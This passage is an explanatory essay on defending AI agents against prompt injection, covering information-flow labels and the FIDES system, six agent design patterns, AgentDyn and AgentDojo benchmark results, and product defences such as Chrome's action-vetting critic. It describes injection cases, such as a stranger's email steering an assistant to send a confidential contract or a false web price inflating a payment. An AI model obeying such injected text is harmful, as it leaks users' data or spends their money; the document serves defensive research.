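CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, which Dorothy Denning described mathematically in 1976. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, work out the rules for agents. Each piece of data x has two labels. One records whether x is trusted, and the other, R(x), is the set of people who may read it. When the system combines x and y, for instance in a summary, the result is trusted only if both parts are, and

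R(x combined with y) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

so only people who may read both parts may read the result. Before the assistant sends anything, the harness checks two conditions.

1. Trusted data must have determined the decision to send and the choice of recipient.
2. Every recipient must be among the people who may read the content.

The strictest version of the first condition also requires the message to be trusted. Costa and colleagues let developers relax this requirement for the message's text, so that the employee can send a client a summary of a web page.

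Suppose the contract is trusted and its permitted readers are the employee and Meyer. The stranger's email is untrusted, and its permitted readers are the employee and the stranger, because they are its recipient and sender. The table applies the two conditions to several messages.

| What the assistant proposes | Did trusted data determine the action? | May the recipient read the content? | Result |
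| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Send Meyer the contract because the employee asked | Yes | Yes | Sent |
| Send the stranger the contract because the stranger's email asked | No | No | Blocked |
| Send Meyer the contract because the stranger's email asked | No | Yes | Blocked |
| Send another client the contract because the employee picked the wrong name | Yes | No | Blocked |
| Send Meyer a summary of both the contract and the stranger's email because the employee asked | Yes | No | Blocked |

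In the last row, the two sets of readers have only the employee in common, so the summary may go to nobody else. In the fourth row, the labels also catch an honest mistake. But they would stop the employee from having a lawyer check the contract until somebody added the lawyer to its permitted readers.

Enforcing only the first condition would let the employee send anything to anyone, on the assumption that a disclosure based only on trusted data is intentional. With only the second, the stranger could trigger the message in the third row, though only to somebody who is already allowed to read the contract.

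Neither condition covers what people can infer from the assistant's behaviour. If the employee asks it to write to Meyer only if a colleague's personnel file mentions sick leave, the message may contain nothing from the file, but anyone who sees it and knows about the request can infer that the file mentions sick leave. Costa and colleagues accept this gap. To close it, the harness would have to block nearly every publicly visible action once the agent had read something confidential.

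### FIDES

Once an ordinary agent following these rules has the stranger's email in its context, every later call counts as untrusted, and the agent can't send anything for the rest of the task. FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, avoids this by hiding data selectively. When a tool returns something that would lower the trust level of the context, the harness stores it in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name, while trusted fields stay visible. The model can pass the variable to another tool, have an isolated model answer a question about it, or open it, after which the restrictions apply.

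The isolated model's answer can also have a fixed form. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to look for a meeting request in today's mail and put the meeting in the calendar. The isolated model first tells the planning model whether there is a request, answering only yes or no. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the details into a variable, and the planning model passes them to the calendar tool without reading them. The mail can influence the plan only by choosing between two outcomes. A policy may allow this, because one bit is too little to carry an instruction, although a stranger could still put a false meeting in the calendar. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 cases, so a careful policy would also limit the number of questions.

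Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, though without these fixed-form answers. The table shows the share of harmless tasks completed in each simulated environment.

| System | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary agent without policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
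| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding data thus restored some of the task completion lost to the policies, except in the travel tasks, where the policies rarely interfered and GPT-4o had trouble working with variables. With o1, a stronger OpenAI model of the time, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, so some of the loss should shrink as models improve.

The researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the ordinary agent without policies and none with policies. The zero is partly due to the setup, because the researchers labelled a field as untrusted if AgentDojo places an attack in it, whereas a firm would have to guess where attacks might come from. They also set aside three cases that AgentDojo counted as successful attacks on FIDES because, in their view, the benchmark had misjudged them or no policy forbade what happened.

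A better model can't remove all of the remaining loss. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final response would solve it regardless of the data. They classify 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks as data dependent, compared with 5% of the workspace tasks. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and the policy is designed to block payments after that.

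### What six design patterns give up

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable safety guarantees. They advise developers to build agents for narrower jobs and ensure that untrusted text an agent has read cannot trigger harmful actions. They describe six ways to do this, each with trade-offs.

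| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads their results | Requests outside the list, and any reaction to results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside text | Changes of plan; outside text can still alter what the calls contain |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a limited answer, such as yes or no | Connections between documents, and detail |
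| Dual LLM | The model with tools handles outside text only by name | Plans that depend on what the text says |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program first, as in CaMeL | Tasks for which nobody can write the program in advance |
| Context minimisation | The harness removes the user's message once the model has turned it into a query | Details of the message that the query left out |

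The last pattern defends against direct injection. A customer who tries to talk a sales assistant into a discount can influence the database query, but the customer's words are removed from the model's context before it writes its reply.

Map-reduce would help the mail assistant with a problem that CaMeL leaves open. If one quarantined model summarises the whole inbox, a stranger's message can still make it leave out somebody else's urgent complaint. If a separate model summarises each message and ordinary code lists the results, the stranger's message can corrupt only its own summary. The drawback is that the employee has to notice without help when two clients are complaining about the same delivery.

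Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also discuss an email assistant, and think its choice and order of actions should rarely depend on untrusted data, so planning first would barely reduce its usefulness. But one of their examples is a request to answer an email with whatever information the sender wants. The plan is always to read, search and reply, while the email determines what the assistant searches for. A hidden instruction in the email could therefore get confidential material into the reply without changing the plan. The condition on permitted readers would limit the damage, because the reply could contain only material that its recipient may read.

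### Tasks that don't fit a fixed plan

None of these designs checks whether outside text is true, and a policy may not cover the detail that an attacker changes. Xiang and colleagues criticise the rule that CaMeL used for payments in AgentDojo, which roughly required that the recipient come from the user and be allowed to see all the payment details. This is too strict when a user asks the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, because the bill supplies the recipient. It is too lax when a user wants to repay a friend for flowers and the agent looks up the price online. A false price on a web page would increase the payment, and the rule would allow it because the recipient is correct. If the rule also required a trusted amount, the user would have to confirm the price, which would make the agent less useful.

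Li and colleagues built AgentDyn to test agents on tasks they can't plan in advance. It has 60 user tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, and 560 attack cases. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's. In each task, the agent must follow at least one helpful instruction from outside, such as a notice on a checkout page to log in first. A system therefore can't succeed by ignoring all outside instructions. The table gives some of the results with GPT-4o.

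| Protection | Harmless tasks completed | Successful attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT, which plans first but lets a model approve changes | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL also completed no AgentDyn tasks with three other models. This confirms that a fixed program can't handle such tasks, but it doesn't show how common they are. Every AgentDyn task requires a change of plan, while very few AgentDojo tasks do, and a firm's real work probably falls somewhere in between. A lack of suitable policies may also have contributed to CaMeL's failures. Ma and colleagues left it out of their own AgentDyn tests because it would need extensive policies for each environment.

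The comparison has other limits. Li and colleagues told the agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, although several of these systems are designed to ask the user in doubtful cases. They chose mostly older models because newer ones have probably been trained on the standard attack, and they concede that their attacks are weak against the latest models. They consider training the model more practical than most of the alternatives. Their example, a Llama model with SecAlign training, completed 55.0% of the tasks, but attacks on it still succeeded 9.0% of the time, a rate that few firms would accept for an assistant with access to contracts.

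In a fixed plan, the planning model can write branches for different outcomes. Xiang and colleagues agree that this helps with a few foreseeable errors, such as a billing service that has moved to a new address. It doesn't help with debugging, where each repair changes what goes wrong next. Branches also let outside text influence which part of the plan runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which applies the approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen, found that this risk remained even with additional defences. With the larger commercial models, those agents kept up to 57% of their usual performance.

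Xiang and colleagues would instead let the agent change its plan, but control how outside text can cause a change. In one proposal, the model first repeats every instruction it is going to follow, and ordinary code searches the context for the source of each one. If the model repeated the stranger's request for the contract, the code would find those words in the email and could block the request or ask the employee. In another proposal, a model writes a small checking program before the agent reads a page, for example one that accepts a revenue figure only from the right cell of a table. Both ideas come from a position paper without experiments, and the first depends on the model accurately listing all the instructions it will follow.

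Beurer-Kellner and colleagues would limit what an agent can be asked to do to get a security guarantee. Xiang and colleagues reply that human assistants also fall for tricks sometimes, and that a general-purpose agent should stay useful while making attacks difficult. The better choice depends on the task. Sending a known client a known file fits a fixed plan, and the guarantee is worth having because a mistake can't be undone. The steps for investigating a server crash can't be fixed in advance, but the firm can let the agent investigate freely if the agent has no access to customer data and no way to send anything out.

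### Use in products

Some of these ideas have reached commercial software. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced on 20 May that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. The toolkit labels content, carries the labels through tool calls and applies policies before a sensitive tool runs. Developers still have to decide which sources to trust and what each tool may do with untrusted data.

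Google's Chrome browser borrows less from the dual LLM pattern and CaMeL, because the Gemini model that plans the agent's actions still reads web pages. Google acknowledges that this makes the model vulnerable to indirect injection. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, which Google says was partly inspired by those two designs, compares each proposed action with what the user wanted. According to Google Cloud, the critic receives only metadata about the action and can veto it, and Chrome also restricts the agent to websites relevant to the task. Text on a web page therefore can't reach the critic directly, but it can still lead the planning model to propose something harmful that looks like part of the task. The pages a browser agent needs often depend on what the first few contain, so Google has kept an agent that can change its plans and added a check that can sometimes be wrong.
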